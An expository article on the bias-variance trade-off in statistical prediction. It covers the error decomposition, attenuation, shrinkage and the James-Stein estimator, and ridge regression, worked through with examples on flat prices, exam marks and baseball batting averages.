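# The bias-variance trade-off: why biased predictions can be best for individuals and misleading for populations

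## Prediction, risk and three meanings of bias

The bias–variance trade-off is a relation between two sources of error in statistical prediction. A method that follows its data very closely has high variance, meaning that its predictions change a lot from one dataset to the next. A method that follows its data less closely gives steadier predictions, but they tend to be off in a consistent direction, which is high bias. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually look for the balance that minimizes error on a new case, and that balance often includes some bias. This is good practice for predicting individual cases, but it can mislead when someone adds up many predictions to describe a population, because the bias remains in the total after the random errors have largely canceled.

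### Predicting one case

Suppose an estate agent wants to estimate what a flat will sell for. The agent knows its floor area, the age of the building and the distance to the nearest station. These are the *features*, X. The sale price is the *outcome*, Y. The features and prices of past sales make up the *training sample*. A fitting procedure, which could be anything from a straight line to a large neural network, uses that sample to produce a *fitted predictor*, a rule g that takes any flat's features and returns a price, g(X). Hogg and Villar (2024) point out in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* that each estimate depends on the whole training sample as well as the features of the case. If the agent had records from other streets, the same flat would get a different price.

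To compare rules, the agent needs a measure of how bad each error is. The usual one is *squared-error loss*, (Y − g(X))², which counts a miss of €20,000 four times as heavily as a miss of €10,000. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss, the average over every case it might be applied to. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because it covers flats that have not sold yet, so fitting procedures use the average loss on the training sample instead. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls that average the empirical risk and treats it as a proxy for the true risk.

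Even with unlimited records the agent could not price every flat exactly. Flats with identical recorded features sell for different sums, because of the view, or the kitchen, or how badly the seller needed to move. Say that flats of one particular kind sell for €280,000, €300,000 or €350,000, equally often. The single guess with the smallest squared error is their mean, €310,000. In thousands, its squared errors add up to 2,600, against 2,900 for the middle price of €300,000. (Under absolute error the middle price wins, 70 to 80, so "best" always means best for some loss.)

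Taking that mean at every value of the features gives the *regression function*, f(x), the average outcome among cases with features x. No rule that uses only these features has lower squared-error risk. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove this by showing that the risk of any other rule g exceeds that of f by exactly the average squared difference between their predictions. Other losses have other ideal rules. *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (2025) calls the rule with the lowest possible risk the "target function", and for squared error this is the regression function.

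The agent's question is about one flat. A city tax office might use the same records to find the average price in a district, the share of flats priced above some threshold, or how much the price rises for each kilometre nearer the centre. These are population figures, and they depend on how prices vary across flats and what those prices vary with. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, review the growing practice of using predictions where real measurements are missing. They explain that many functions of the features give low prediction error, but only some preserve the relationship that a given population figure measures. So the best rule for the agent's flat need not be the best one for the tax office's district figures.

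### Three quantities called bias

In statistics, "bias" has at least three meanings, and much of the confusion about pooled predictions comes from mixing them up. The word also refers to unfairness to a group and to the systematic errors in human judgement that psychologists study, but those are separate matters.

*Estimator bias* is a property of the fitting procedure. If the agent ran the same procedure on many fresh sets of past sales, the price it gave to one kind of flat would vary. The estimator bias at x is the average of those prices minus f(x). If flats of that kind sell for €310,000 on average and the procedure gives €295,000 on average, the estimator bias is −€15,000. The variance is the scatter of the prices around their own average. Estimator bias is the bias in "bias–variance trade-off". Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* uses the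 same sense, and applies bias and variance to neural networks by treating a network as another way of estimating a regression function.

*Mean error* is the average of prediction minus outcome over a population or group. If the agent's rule prices the city's flats €5,000 too high on average, its mean error is €5,000. The mean error can be zero even when every price is wrong, as long as the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It can also be zero for the city but large for one district.

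*Attenuation* means that when cases are grouped by their true value, the average prediction for each group lies nearer the overall average than the true value does. For flats that sold for €600,000, the rule's average prediction will usually be lower, say €520,000, while for flats that sold for €200,000 it may be €240,000. The *attenuation factor*, k, is the slope of predictions on true values, and it equals 1 when there is no attenuation. Here a €400,000 difference in real prices becomes a €280,000 difference in predicted prices, so k is 0.7.

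Mean error and attenuation are easy to confuse, partly because "unbiased" can mean the absence of either. Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP is a Good Thing*, defended best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which animal breeders use to estimate the genetic merit of bulls from their daughters' milk yields. Despite the name, BLUP pulls its estimates toward the average. In Robinson's illustration, three bulls have daughters yielding 10 units more than those of a fourth bull in the same herds. Ordinary least squares puts each of the three 10 units ahead of the fourth. BLUP, on the assumption that bulls differ much less than individual cows do, puts them only 2.1 to 2.4 units ahead. BLUP is unbiased in the sense that the average estimate equals the average merit, which is zero mean error. Many people take "unbiased" to mean that bulls of a given true merit will receive that merit on average, which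 would be no attenuation and is false for BLUP.

Robinson thought that new terminology might be a good idea, but none has become standard. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, use "conditional prediction bias" for what Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, calls "attenuation bias". Salerno and colleagues use "estimator bias" for a different quantity, the gap between a true population figure and the figure that predictions would give even with endless data.

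### A perfect predictor that is still attenuated

A very small example separates the three. Let the true value Y vary across a population with mean 0 and variance 1. The only feature is a noisy reading of it,

X = Y + noise,

where the noise is independent of Y and also has mean 0 and variance 1. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. One can think of Y as a student's real ability, measured from the average, and of X as the mark in a single exam where luck matters as much as ability.

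Consider rules of the form cX. The prediction error is Y − cX = (1 − c)Y − c × noise, and since Y and the noise are independent with variance 1, the risk is

(1 − c)² + c².

Taking the mark at face value (c = 1) gives a risk of 1, and so does ignoring it and predicting the average for everybody (c = 0). The risk is lowest, at 0.5, when c = 1/2. With normal distributions no nonlinear rule does better, so the regression function is f(x) = x/2. Course notes for Iowa State University's *Stat 471/571* explain the intuition using sports players instead of students. The best prediction for each player would be the overall average if all players were equally good, and the player's observed performance if there were no noise. Real cases fall in between, so the best predictor moves the observation part of the way toward the average.

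The estimator bias of X/2 is zero because X/2 is the regression function. A researcher who did not know the formula could fit a least-squares line to 100 students. The fitted coefficient would typically be within about 0.05 of one half and would average one half over repeated samples, so this procedure has no estimator bias either. The mean error is also zero, since both Y and X/2 average 0.

Students with true ability Y = 2 get marks that average 2, because their luck averages zero. The rule halves each mark, so their predictions average 1, and predictions for students with Y = −2 average −1. The attenuation factor is 0.5. The predictions have variance 2/4 = 0.5, half that of the abilities, so anyone who used them to describe the whole student body would underestimate the number of very strong and very weak students.

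The attenuation appears only when students are grouped by ability. When they are grouped by prediction, those with a prediction of 1 do have an average ability of 1. These students had a mark of 2, but many are people of more ordinary ability who had a good day, because there are more such people. A common check, regressing true values on predictions, therefore misses the attenuation completely. Its slope is exactly 1 in this example, while regressing predictions on true values gives a slope of 0.5.

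This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. Lee and Chen show that when least-squares predictions use the population's true coefficients rather than estimates from a sample, the slope of predictions on outcomes equals R², the share of the outcome's variance that the features account for. The average error at a true value y is then (R² − 1) times the deviation of y from the mean. In the example, R² is 0.5, so the average error at Y = 2 is −0.5 × 2 = −1, as before. The slope is also R² for any regression function, straight or curved, because the covariance of f(X) with Y always equals the variance of f(X). Attenuation disappears only when the features determine the outcome completely.

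Neither more data nor a more complex model removes this shrinkage. Ting, an astronomer, works with features that carry measurement error and gives the factor for a single feature as k = 1/(1 + (s/r)²), where s is the standard deviation of the measurement error and r that of the true values. When the true spread is ten times the error, k is 0.99. At three times it is 0.90, and when the two are equal it is 0.5, as in the exam example. Ting also trained a neural network with more than 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy cases. On held-out cases, its predictions had slopes of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 against the true values when the true spread was 0.3, 1 and 3 times the error. The slopes from a straight-line fit varied with this ratio in the same way.

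Ting treats this as a fault to repair, which it is for an astronomer who wants the law connecting the true quantities. But X/2 is the best prediction for someone who has one noisy reading and wants the smallest expected squared error.

An infinite training sample would still give X/2 in the exam example, so the attenuation there cannot be a result of limited data. Salerno and colleagues list attenuation among the errors that come from finite data, because training on squared error trades some bias for lower variance, and they expect such errors to shrink as training data grow. Part of the attenuation in a real model may well shrink in this way.

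### What regularisation adds

Finite data can add further bias. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), which concerns poverty maps made from satellite images, names noise and a shortage of training data as two conditions under which pulling predictions toward the middle of the training data minimises error. Noise in the features attenuates the regression function itself, while a shortage of data is a reason for *regularisation*, which is any method, such as a penalty on large coefficients, that limits how closely a fitted model follows its training sample. Suppose that a penalty lowers the exam coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 on average. A mark of 2 now leads to an average prediction of 0.8 where the regression function gives 1, an estimator bias of −0.2, and students with a true ability of 2 get 0.8 on average instead of 1.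 With data on plenty of students, this adds more error through bias than it removes through lower variance. When data are scarce, a suitable penalty can reduce the variance by more than the squared bias it adds.

The table compares four rules, each taken as the average result of some fitting procedure, with the variance from the training sample left out.

| Rule | Estimator bias at X = 2 | Mean error | Attenuation factor k | Variance of predictions | Risk |
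|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4X (penalised) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| X/2 + 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

Hogg and Villar attribute the danger of pooling predictions to the non-zero bias of the lowest-risk methods. The first row suggests that this bias is only part of the cause, since X/2 has no estimator bias and its predictions still have half the variance they should. Their simulation, in which a neural network estimates the ages of artificial stars, also suggests this, because the distortion shrinks as the features carry more information about age, as it would under attenuation.

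The last row uses the raw mark as the prediction. It has no attenuation, so students of any given ability get the right prediction on average, but its risk is twice that of X/2. Its estimator bias at a mark of 2 is 1, because students with that mark have an average ability of 1. Its variance is 2, twice the true variance of ability, whereas the variance of X/2 is half the true variance.

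## Splitting expected error into bias, variance and noise

The estate agent's price for a flat can be wrong because similar flats sell for different sums (noise), because the fitting procedure has estimator bias, and because the agent holds one set of past sales rather than another (variance). Under squared-error loss, the contributions of these three sources add up exactly to the expected error. Geman and colleagues stated this identity for machine learning in 1992, and it became the field's usual way to explain why a method does well or badly on new cases.

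### The derivation

For flats with a given set of features x, both the sale price Y of the next such flat and the training sample D are random. D could have been any sample of the same size from the same market. The prediction g is a single number once D is known, but it varies from one D to another. E_Y denotes an average over sale prices at x, and E_D denotes an average over training samples. Y and g are independent because the next flat is not in the training sample.

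Start by holding the training sample fixed and averaging over sale prices only. Split the error at the regression function f:

Y − g = (Y − f) + (f − g).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (Y − f)² + (f − g)², plus a cross term 2(Y − f)(f − g). With D fixed, f − g is a constant. The factor Y − f averages zero, because f is by definition the average of Y at x. The cross term therefore averages zero as well, leaving

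E_Y[(Y − g)²] = E_Y[(Y − f)²] + (f − g)².

The first term on the right is the *noise*, the variance of sale prices among flats with the same features. It does not depend on the training sample or the procedure, so the agent cannot lower it with these features.

Now average the other term over training samples. Let ḡ = E_D[g] be the average prediction, and split f − g at that point:

f − g = (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g).

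Squaring again produces a cross term, 2(f − ḡ)(ḡ − g). This time f − ḡ is the constant, since neither f nor ḡ depends on which sample the agent drew, and ḡ − g averages zero over samples by the definition of ḡ. So the cross term vanishes again and the expected squared error at x is

E_Y[(Y − f)²] + (ḡ − f)² + E_D[(g − ḡ)²],

or noise plus squared estimator bias plus variance. Averaging this sum over all the flats in the market gives the expected risk of the procedure. (Geman and colleagues call the squared term simply "bias", and much of the later literature follows them.)

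The flats that sell for €280,000, €300,000 or €350,000 can be used to check the decomposition. Their average price is €310,000, and with prices in thousands of euros, the noise is 2,600/3, or about 867. Suppose the procedure predicts 275 from half of all training samples and 315 from the other half. The average prediction is 295, so the squared bias is 15² = 225, and the variance is 20² = 400. Noise, squared bias and variance add up to about 1,492. Computing the error directly gives the same result. The expected squared error is about 2,092 for a prediction of 275 and about 892 for a prediction of 315, and their average is 1,492.

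Both steps use the independence of Y and g. If the flat had been in the training sample, its own sale price would have pulled the fitted price toward itself. The first cross term would then be negative, and the average loss on the training sample would be lower than the loss on new flats.

The decomposition also describes a procedure, not any single fitted rule. An agent with one training sample sees only one value of g, so it cannot tell how much of its error is bias. The average prediction ḡ may also be one the procedure could never produce. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) gives the example of decision stumps, which are rules with a single yes-or-no split. An average of many stumps has many steps and is not itself a stump. Estimator bias is therefore a different quantity from the error of the best rule in the class. *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*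 (Brown and Ali, 2024) develops this distinction in general.

### What moves the two terms

With some methods, such as *nearest-neighbour* prediction, bias tends to rise as variance falls, though the identity alone does not require this. The agent prices a flat at the average of the k most similar past sales. With k = 1, the estimate is a single sale price, noise included, so its variance is about 867 for the flats above. Its bias is small if a very similar flat has sold. With k = 10, averaging cuts the variance to about 87, but some of the ten flats are larger or further from the station, and their prices move the estimate away from f. When k equals the whole sample, every flat in the city gets the same estimate, which hardly changes from one sample to another but is badly biased for almost every flat.

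Geman and colleagues concluded from such examples that a method flexible enough to fit almost any relationship is sensitive to chance features of its training sample and needs very many cases. A method with strong assumptions needs far fewer, but its assumptions are probably wrong for a complicated problem. The researchers called this the bias/variance dilemma and thought that harder problems, such as machine perception, would need carefully chosen biases.

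It is less clear how far the tendency holds for neural networks. Their experiments on artificial data showed the expected trade-off as they added units to a network, but the results on handwritten digits were more complicated. Heskes cites more recent work that casts doubt on the old rule that variance grows with model complexity. The identity still holds for any procedure whose predictions have a finite variance.

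### Why a little bias pays

Squared bias and variance add equally to expected error, so a procedure that introduces some bias lowers the error if it reduces variance by more than it raises squared bias. The case of a single measurement is enough to show that such a trade-off is always available.

Suppose that a laboratory wants to know a quantity m and has one measurement of it, Z, which is right on average and has variance v. The natural estimate is Z. Consider instead cZ, with c somewhere between 0 and 1. Over repeated measurements cZ averages cm, so its bias is (c − 1)m, and its variance is c²v. The expected squared distance from m is therefore

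c²v + (1 − c)²m².

The expected error has no noise term because the target is m itself. Predicting a second measurement instead would add v to every figure, whatever c is.

Lowering c slightly from 1 to 1 − e reduces the variance from v to v(1 − 2e + e²), a fall of about 2ev, and raises the squared bias from zero to e²m². If e is 0.01, the variance falls by almost 2 per cent and the squared bias rises to one ten-thousandth of m². The fall in variance is roughly proportional to e and the rise in squared bias to e², so a small enough amount of shrinkage always reduces the expected error, however big m is.

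The best amount follows from setting the derivative with respect to c, which is 2cv − 2(1 − c)m², equal to zero:

c = m²/(m² + v).

At this value the risk is cv, which is below the risk v of the raw measurement. When m is much larger than v, c is close to 1 and shrinkage barely reduces the risk. When v equals m, the best c is one half and the risk halves. The table gives the case m = v = 1.

| c | Variance | Squared bias | Risk |
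|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shrinking the measurement by 10 per cent achieves more than a third of the possible reduction in expected error and adds 0.01 of squared bias. At the other end of the table, predicting 0 regardless of the measurement gives the same expected error as using the measurement unchanged.

Pleiss and Campbell (2024) work through the same example in their university lecture slides, *04 Bias and variance*, using the average of five observations of a quantity whose true value is 1. Each observation has variance 1, so the average has variance 0.2. The best multiplier, which depends on the true value, is 0.83. Using it lowers the expected error in predicting a sixth observation from 1.2 to 1.17.

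The best c depends on m, which is what the laboratory is trying to find out, so a value of c chosen without knowing m can make the estimate worse. With v = 1, the rule c = 0.5 has a risk of (1 + m²)/4, which exceeds the unadjusted measurement's risk of 1 when m² is greater than 3. At m = 5 the risk is 6.5.

Milder shrinkage is safer. cZ beats Z when m² is less than v(1 + c)/(1 − c), a limit of 3v for c = 0.5 and 19v for c = 0.9. At m = 5, c = 0.9 has a risk of 1.06, barely worse than no shrinkage. But milder shrinkage also gains less when m is near zero, where the risk is 0.81 for c = 0.9 and 0.25 for c = 0.5. No fixed c below 1 helps for every m, so analysts estimate how much to shrink from data, for instance from held-out cases or from many similar quantities.

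In some problems, the best value of c does not depend on the unknown quantity. One example is estimating the variance of a normal population from N observations. The usual method divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by N − 1, which gives an unbiased estimate. The tutorial *Bias-Variance Decomposition of Mean Squared Error* (2019) compares other divisors. Dividing by N gives an estimate that is too low on average but has a smaller mean squared error whenever N is above 2, and dividing by N + 1 gives the smallest error. With ten observations and a true variance of 1, the mean squared errors are 0.222, 0.190 and 0.182 for divisors of 9, 10 and 11. The variance v of the unbiased estimate is 2/(N − 1) times the square of the true value m, so m² cancels from the formula for c, m²/(m² + v), and leaves (N − 1)/(N + 1). Multiplying the unbiased estimate by this factor is the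 same as dividing by N + 1 instead of N − 1, so N + 1 is the best divisor whatever the true variance is.

### One rule, two averages

The rule "halve the number" also solved the exam example, but it had no estimator bias there and has a bias of −m/2 here. The results differ because the two calculations average over different things. The exam example treated the mark as a feature and averaged over all students with the same mark. In the laboratory, the true value stays fixed while the measurement varies, as if one student sat the exam over and over. The attenuation that appeared when students were grouped by ability is estimator bias when the ability is treated as a fixed unknown and the mark as the data.

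With v = 1, as in the exam example, a student of ability m has an expected squared error of (1 + m²)/4 if the mark is halved and 1 if the raw mark is used. Halving gives a lower error on average, but the raw mark gives a lower expected error for students whose ability is more than about 1.73 from the mean, roughly one in twelve.

### Losses that split the same way

Squared error suits prices and measurements, while *log loss* usually suits probability forecasts. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It also splits into noise, bias and variance, as does a family of losses called *Bregman divergences*.

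Each member of the family comes from a convex curve F. To find the loss for a prediction p and an outcome y, draw the tangent to the curve at p and measure how far the curve lies above that tangent at y:

F(y) − F(p) − F′(p)(y − p).

The Bregman divergence built from the curve F(y) = y² is the squared error, (y − p)². For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the curve y log y + (1 − y) log(1 − y) gives log loss. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) proves the split for all Bregman divergences in the same two steps as for squared error. The noise is the expected loss of predicting f, which is still the average outcome. The bias is the loss from f to a central prediction, and the variance is the average loss from that central prediction to the individual predictions.

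The central prediction is the point at which the slope of F equals the average of its slopes at the individual predictions, so it can differ from their plain average. For log loss, the slope is the logarithm of the odds, so the central prediction is found by averaging log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. Suppose that half of all training samples lead to a forecast of 0.9 and half to 0.5. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the central prediction is 0.75, while the plain average is 0.7.

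If the true probability is 0.75, this procedure has no bias under log loss. Its expected loss of 0.674 consists of 0.562 of noise and 0.112 of variance. But its forecasts average 0.7, five percentage points below the truth. An analyst who adds up such forecasts to count cases needs their ordinary average to be right, which zero bias under log loss does not guarantee.

### Losses that do not

Researchers spent years looking for a similar split for absolute error and for *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, but they proposed incompatible definitions. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* attributes the differences to disagreement over which properties bias and variance should have.

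Heskes asked which losses can be split in the same way as squared error. In what he calls a "clean" decomposition, expected loss is the sum of a noise term that does not depend on the predictions, a variance term that does not depend on the outcomes, and a bias term that compares one central outcome with one central prediction. He proved that, among continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when prediction and outcome coincide, only Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition, along with versions of them that first apply a reversible change of scale to outcomes and predictions. The only symmetric loss among these is squared distance, up to such a change of scale.

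Expanding (y − p)² gives y² − 2yp + p², where only the middle term contains both the outcome y and the prediction p. Because that term is proportional to p, averaging it over predictions replaces p with its mean, whatever the value of y. The same central prediction can therefore be used for every outcome.

Heskes's proof shows that a clean split requires such a product. If two possible predictions change slightly but the central prediction stays the same, the bias does not change. The expected loss and the variance must then change by the same amount for every outcome. Only a loss whose mixed part is a function of the outcome times a function of the prediction, or a sum of such products, meets this condition.

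Expected absolute error cannot always be split into the distance between the outcome and a central prediction, plus a variance that is the same for every outcome. Suppose a procedure predicts 0 for half of all training samples and 2 for the other half. Its expected absolute error is 1 whether the outcome is 0, 1 or 2. Equal losses at 0 and 2 require a central prediction of 1. This is a distance of 1 from each, so the variance must be 0. But then the loss at an outcome of 1 would be 0, when it is actually 1. Under squared error, the losses at the three outcomes are 2, 1 and 2, which match a central prediction of 1 and a variance of 1.

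Bregman divergences are convex in the outcome, which makes them sensitive to outliers, as Heskes points out. Losses that are less sensitive to outliers are not Bregman divergences, and they do not split cleanly into bias and variance.

Under zero-one loss, bias and variance do not simply add, because variance can reduce the error. Suppose that a procedure assigns a case to class 1 under 70 per cent of training samples and to class 0 under the rest. Its error rate is 0.3 if the right answer is class 1 and 0.7 if the right answer is class 0, whereas always predicting class 1 would give error rates of 0 and 1. Domingos shows in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* that, for two-class problems in general, variance adds to the error on cases that the procedure usually gets right and reduces it on cases that it usually gets wrong. Domingos thinks this helps to explain why unstable methods such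 as decision trees classify so well even with little data.

### How bias can leave a classification correct

A classifier often estimates the probability f that a case belongs to class 1 and chooses class 1 if the estimate is above one half. Most errors in the estimate don't change this choice. If f is 0.8, for example, estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 both lead to the best choice. The decision gets worse only if the estimate falls on the opposite side of one half from f. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, shows that the error rate at a given x exceeds the lowest possible rate by |2f − 1| times the probability of this happening.

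Suppose that the true probability f is 0.8, and compare two procedures whose estimates are roughly normally distributed. The first procedure's estimates average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second's average only 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The unbiased procedure has a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.04 against 0.0425. But its estimates fall below one half about 6.7 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent for the biased procedure. The unbiased procedure therefore errs on 24 per cent of such cases and the biased one on 21.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the best possible rule.

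Friedman's simulations showed a much larger difference. Each case had 20 features and belonged to class 1 exactly when one particular feature was above its midpoint. Friedman used nearest neighbours and looked for the best k separately for estimating probabilities and for classifying. Increasing the training sample from 100 to 12,800 cases only halved the squared error of the estimated probabilities, from 0.165 to 0.083, but cut the classification error from 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. With 12,800 cases, the best k was 17 for estimating probabilities and 7,953 for classifying. Averaging over well over half of the training sample pulls the estimates towards one half, which makes them poor as probabilities, but they are stable enough that they usually stay on the correct side of one half.

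Friedman offers the same explanation for the success of *naive Bayes*, a method that treats features as independent within each class. This assumption is nearly always false and badly distorts the method's probability estimates, yet the method often classifies as well as more sophisticated ones.

This protection depends on the direction of the bias. Heavy averaging moves every estimate toward the overall share of class 1 in the training sample. When the classes are equally common, that share is one half, which is also the threshold, so averaging does not move estimates across it. Friedman then made class 1 three times as common as class 0, so that estimates moved toward 0.75 instead. If a case certainly belongs to class 0, an estimate that moves more than two thirds of the way to 0.75 is above one half, and the case is misclassified however little the estimates vary. With 12,800 training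 cases, the lowest error rate Friedman could reach was 10.5 per cent, using only 9 neighbours. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate made averaging move them toward one half again, and the error rate fell to 1.6 per cent with 4,400 neighbours.

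## Regularised estimators and how their strength is chosen

A laboratory with a single measurement can only guess how far to shrink it, but one with several can use them together to estimate how far to shrink them. Charles Stein, a statistician at Stanford, built a theorem on this fact in the 1950s. Ridge regression and related penalties apply the same idea to a model's coefficients. Analysts usually set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths and testing each on cases left out of the fitting.

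### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose the laboratory measures p unrelated quantities once each. Measurement X_i equals the true value θ_i plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves, which have a total expected squared error of p. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that when there are three or more quantities, but not when there are one or two, some other method does at least as well for every possible set of true values and better for some.

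To see why, multiply every measurement by the same number c. If T is the sum of the squared true values, the total expected error is

c²p + (1 − c)²T,

which is lowest at c = T/(T + p), or 1 − p/(T + p). Nobody knows T. But T + p is the average value of S, the sum of the squared *measurements*, because noise adds 1 to the expected square of each. So 1 − p/S is a reasonable guess at the best multiplier. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a slightly milder version,

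estimate of θ_i = (1 − (p − 2)/S) X_i,

and showed that for p of 3 or more its total expected error is below p whatever the true values are.

The proof is short if one grants a fact about normal variables with variance 1: for a well-behaved function h, the average of (X − θ)h(X) equals the average slope of h. Take the estimate X_i − bX_i/S, leaving b open for now. Its squared error is

(X_i − θ_i)² − 2b(X_i − θ_i)X_i/S + b²X_i²/S².

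Now add up over all the quantities and average. The first terms give p, and the last give b² times the average of 1/S. For the middle terms, the slope of X_i/S with respect to X_i is 1/S − 2X_i²/S², and these slopes add up to (p − 2)/S. The total expected error is therefore

p − [2b(p − 2) − b²] × (average of 1/S).

The bracket is largest at b = p − 2, where it equals (p − 2)². With two quantities the bracket is −b², so no choice of b helps.

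If all the true values are 0, the average of 1/S is 1/(p − 2), and the total expected error is 2 however many quantities there are. As the true values move away from 0, the error climbs toward p without reaching it. Zero is an arbitrary centre, and analysts more often shrink toward the average of the measurements. This version replaces p − 2 by p − 3 and S by the sum of squared distances from that average, and its guarantee requires at least four quantities instead of three. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with 20 true values that vary as much as the noise does. The raw measurements have a total expected error of 20. An analyst who knew the centre and spread of the true values could reduce this to 10, and the James–Stein rule, which estimates both, reduces it to 11.5.

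Stigler (1990) explains the result with the two regression lines from the exam example, where students of a given ability had an average mark equal to that ability, but students with a given mark had an average ability of only half that mark. Using the raw measurement means using the line that predicts measurements from true values. The laboratory needs the line that predicts true values from measurements, which is flatter, and the James–Stein rule estimates its slope. With only one or two points, a least-squares line passes through all of them whichever variable is predicted from the other, so there is nothing to gain.

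The quantities can be unrelated. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss an analyst who estimates the share of foreign cars in Chicago together with the batting averages of 18 baseball players. Shrinking all 19 figures toward their common average, about 27 per cent, lowers the total expected error. But if 40 per cent of the sampled cars are foreign, the analyst can enter either 40 per cent foreign or 60 per cent domestic. Either figure would shrink downward, so the two estimates would add up to less than 100 per cent. The theorem holds for either choice because it concerns only the total expected error.

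### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known test is in Efron and Morris's *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975). They used the batting averages (the share of at-bats that end in a hit) of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of it. After a transformation that gave the averages a noise variance of about 1, the formula kept 21 per cent of each player's distance from the group average. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave the closer estimate for 15 of the 18 players.

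One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included because he was an unusually good hitter. Clemente began the season batting .400. The shrunken estimate was .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season, so on the ordinary scale his raw average was too high by almost the same amount as the shrunken estimate was too low. But this was a single season, and a lucky start had inflated his raw average.

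The textbook chapter repeats the exercise with 90 at-bats per player, half of them simulated, and finds a smaller gain, with total squared error falling from .0425 to .0218. It then simulates 1,000 starts to the season, treating each player's later average as the truth. Shrinkage gives a much lower total error but does worse for four players, the two best hitters and the two worst. For Clemente, the typical error rises from .049 to .077, and all 1,000 shrunken estimates are too low. This is estimator bias in the ordinary sense, and the theorem does not limit it for any one player.

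Stein had already noticed this in 1956. Suppose that 99 of 100 quantities are 0 and one is 10. The best common multiplier for the estimates is one half, which cuts the total expected squared error from 100 to about 50. About half of the remaining error comes from the one unusual quantity, whose expected squared error rises from 1 to about 25. Stein remarked that this concentration of error may be intolerable for some purposes, and recommended splitting large collections into groups before shrinking.

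Efron and Morris preferred to limit how far any estimate may move from the raw average. When they capped the movement at about 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's estimate became .351, close to the truth, and the total squared error was still about a third that of the raw averages. The cap keeps about 80 per cent of the expected reduction in total error and lowers the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.6 to 1.5 times that of the raw average.

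### Ridge regression

Some regression coefficients are much harder to estimate than others. The estate agent's records may include both floor area and number of rooms, which rise together. The records then show clearly how the price changes when both go up, but give little information about flats that have more rooms without more area. Least squares still produces a coefficient for each, and the two can be large, have opposite signs, and differ considerably in the next sample.

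Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and each is scaled so that its squared values add up to 1 over the sample. Let d² be how much the data vary along a given combination of features, and σ² the noise variance of the outcome. Then d² is 1.9 along the combination where both features rise, and 0.1 along the one where one rises and the other falls. A least-squares coefficient has variance σ²/d², which is 0.53σ² for the first combination and 10σ² for the second.

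*Ridge regression* minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of squared coefficients, where the analyst chooses λ. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) introduced the method to statisticians in *Ridge Regression*, though numerical analysts already used it as Tikhonov regularisation. Any λ above 0 gives a unique solution, even when there are more features than cases and least squares has infinitely many solutions (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Analysts normally leave the intercept out, so that the penalty shrinks the predicted differences between cases but not their general level.

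Along one direction of the data the calculation is simple. If z is the least-squares coefficient, moving to another value b raises the sum of squared errors by d²(b − z)². Ridge therefore minimises d²(b − z)² + λb², and the solution is

b = d²/(d² + λ) × z.

In directions where the data vary a lot, d² is large and the factor is close to 1. In the flat example with λ = 0.1, the factors are 0.95 and 0.5, and the variance in the poorly measured direction falls from 10σ² to 2.5σ².

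If β is the true coefficient in the direction, the ridge coefficient has bias −λβ/(d² + λ) and variance σ²d²/(d² + λ)². The expected squared error is

[λ²β² + σ²d²]/(d² + λ)².

This is the single-measurement problem again, with β as the unknown and σ²/d² as the variance of the measurement. The best multiplier is β²/(β² + σ²/d²), which ridge produces when

λ = σ²/β².

The best λ for a direction does not depend on how much the data vary along it, so one λ suits every direction in which the true coefficient has the same size.

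When d² = 4, σ² = 1 and β = 0.5, least squares is unbiased with variance 1/4, and the best λ is 1/0.25 = 4.

| λ | Shrinkage factor | Variance | Squared bias | Risk for the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The best λ halves the risk, and a λ four times too large or too small still achieves about two thirds of that reduction. But if β is 2 and the analyst uses λ = 4, the risk is 1.06, compared with 0.25 for least squares.

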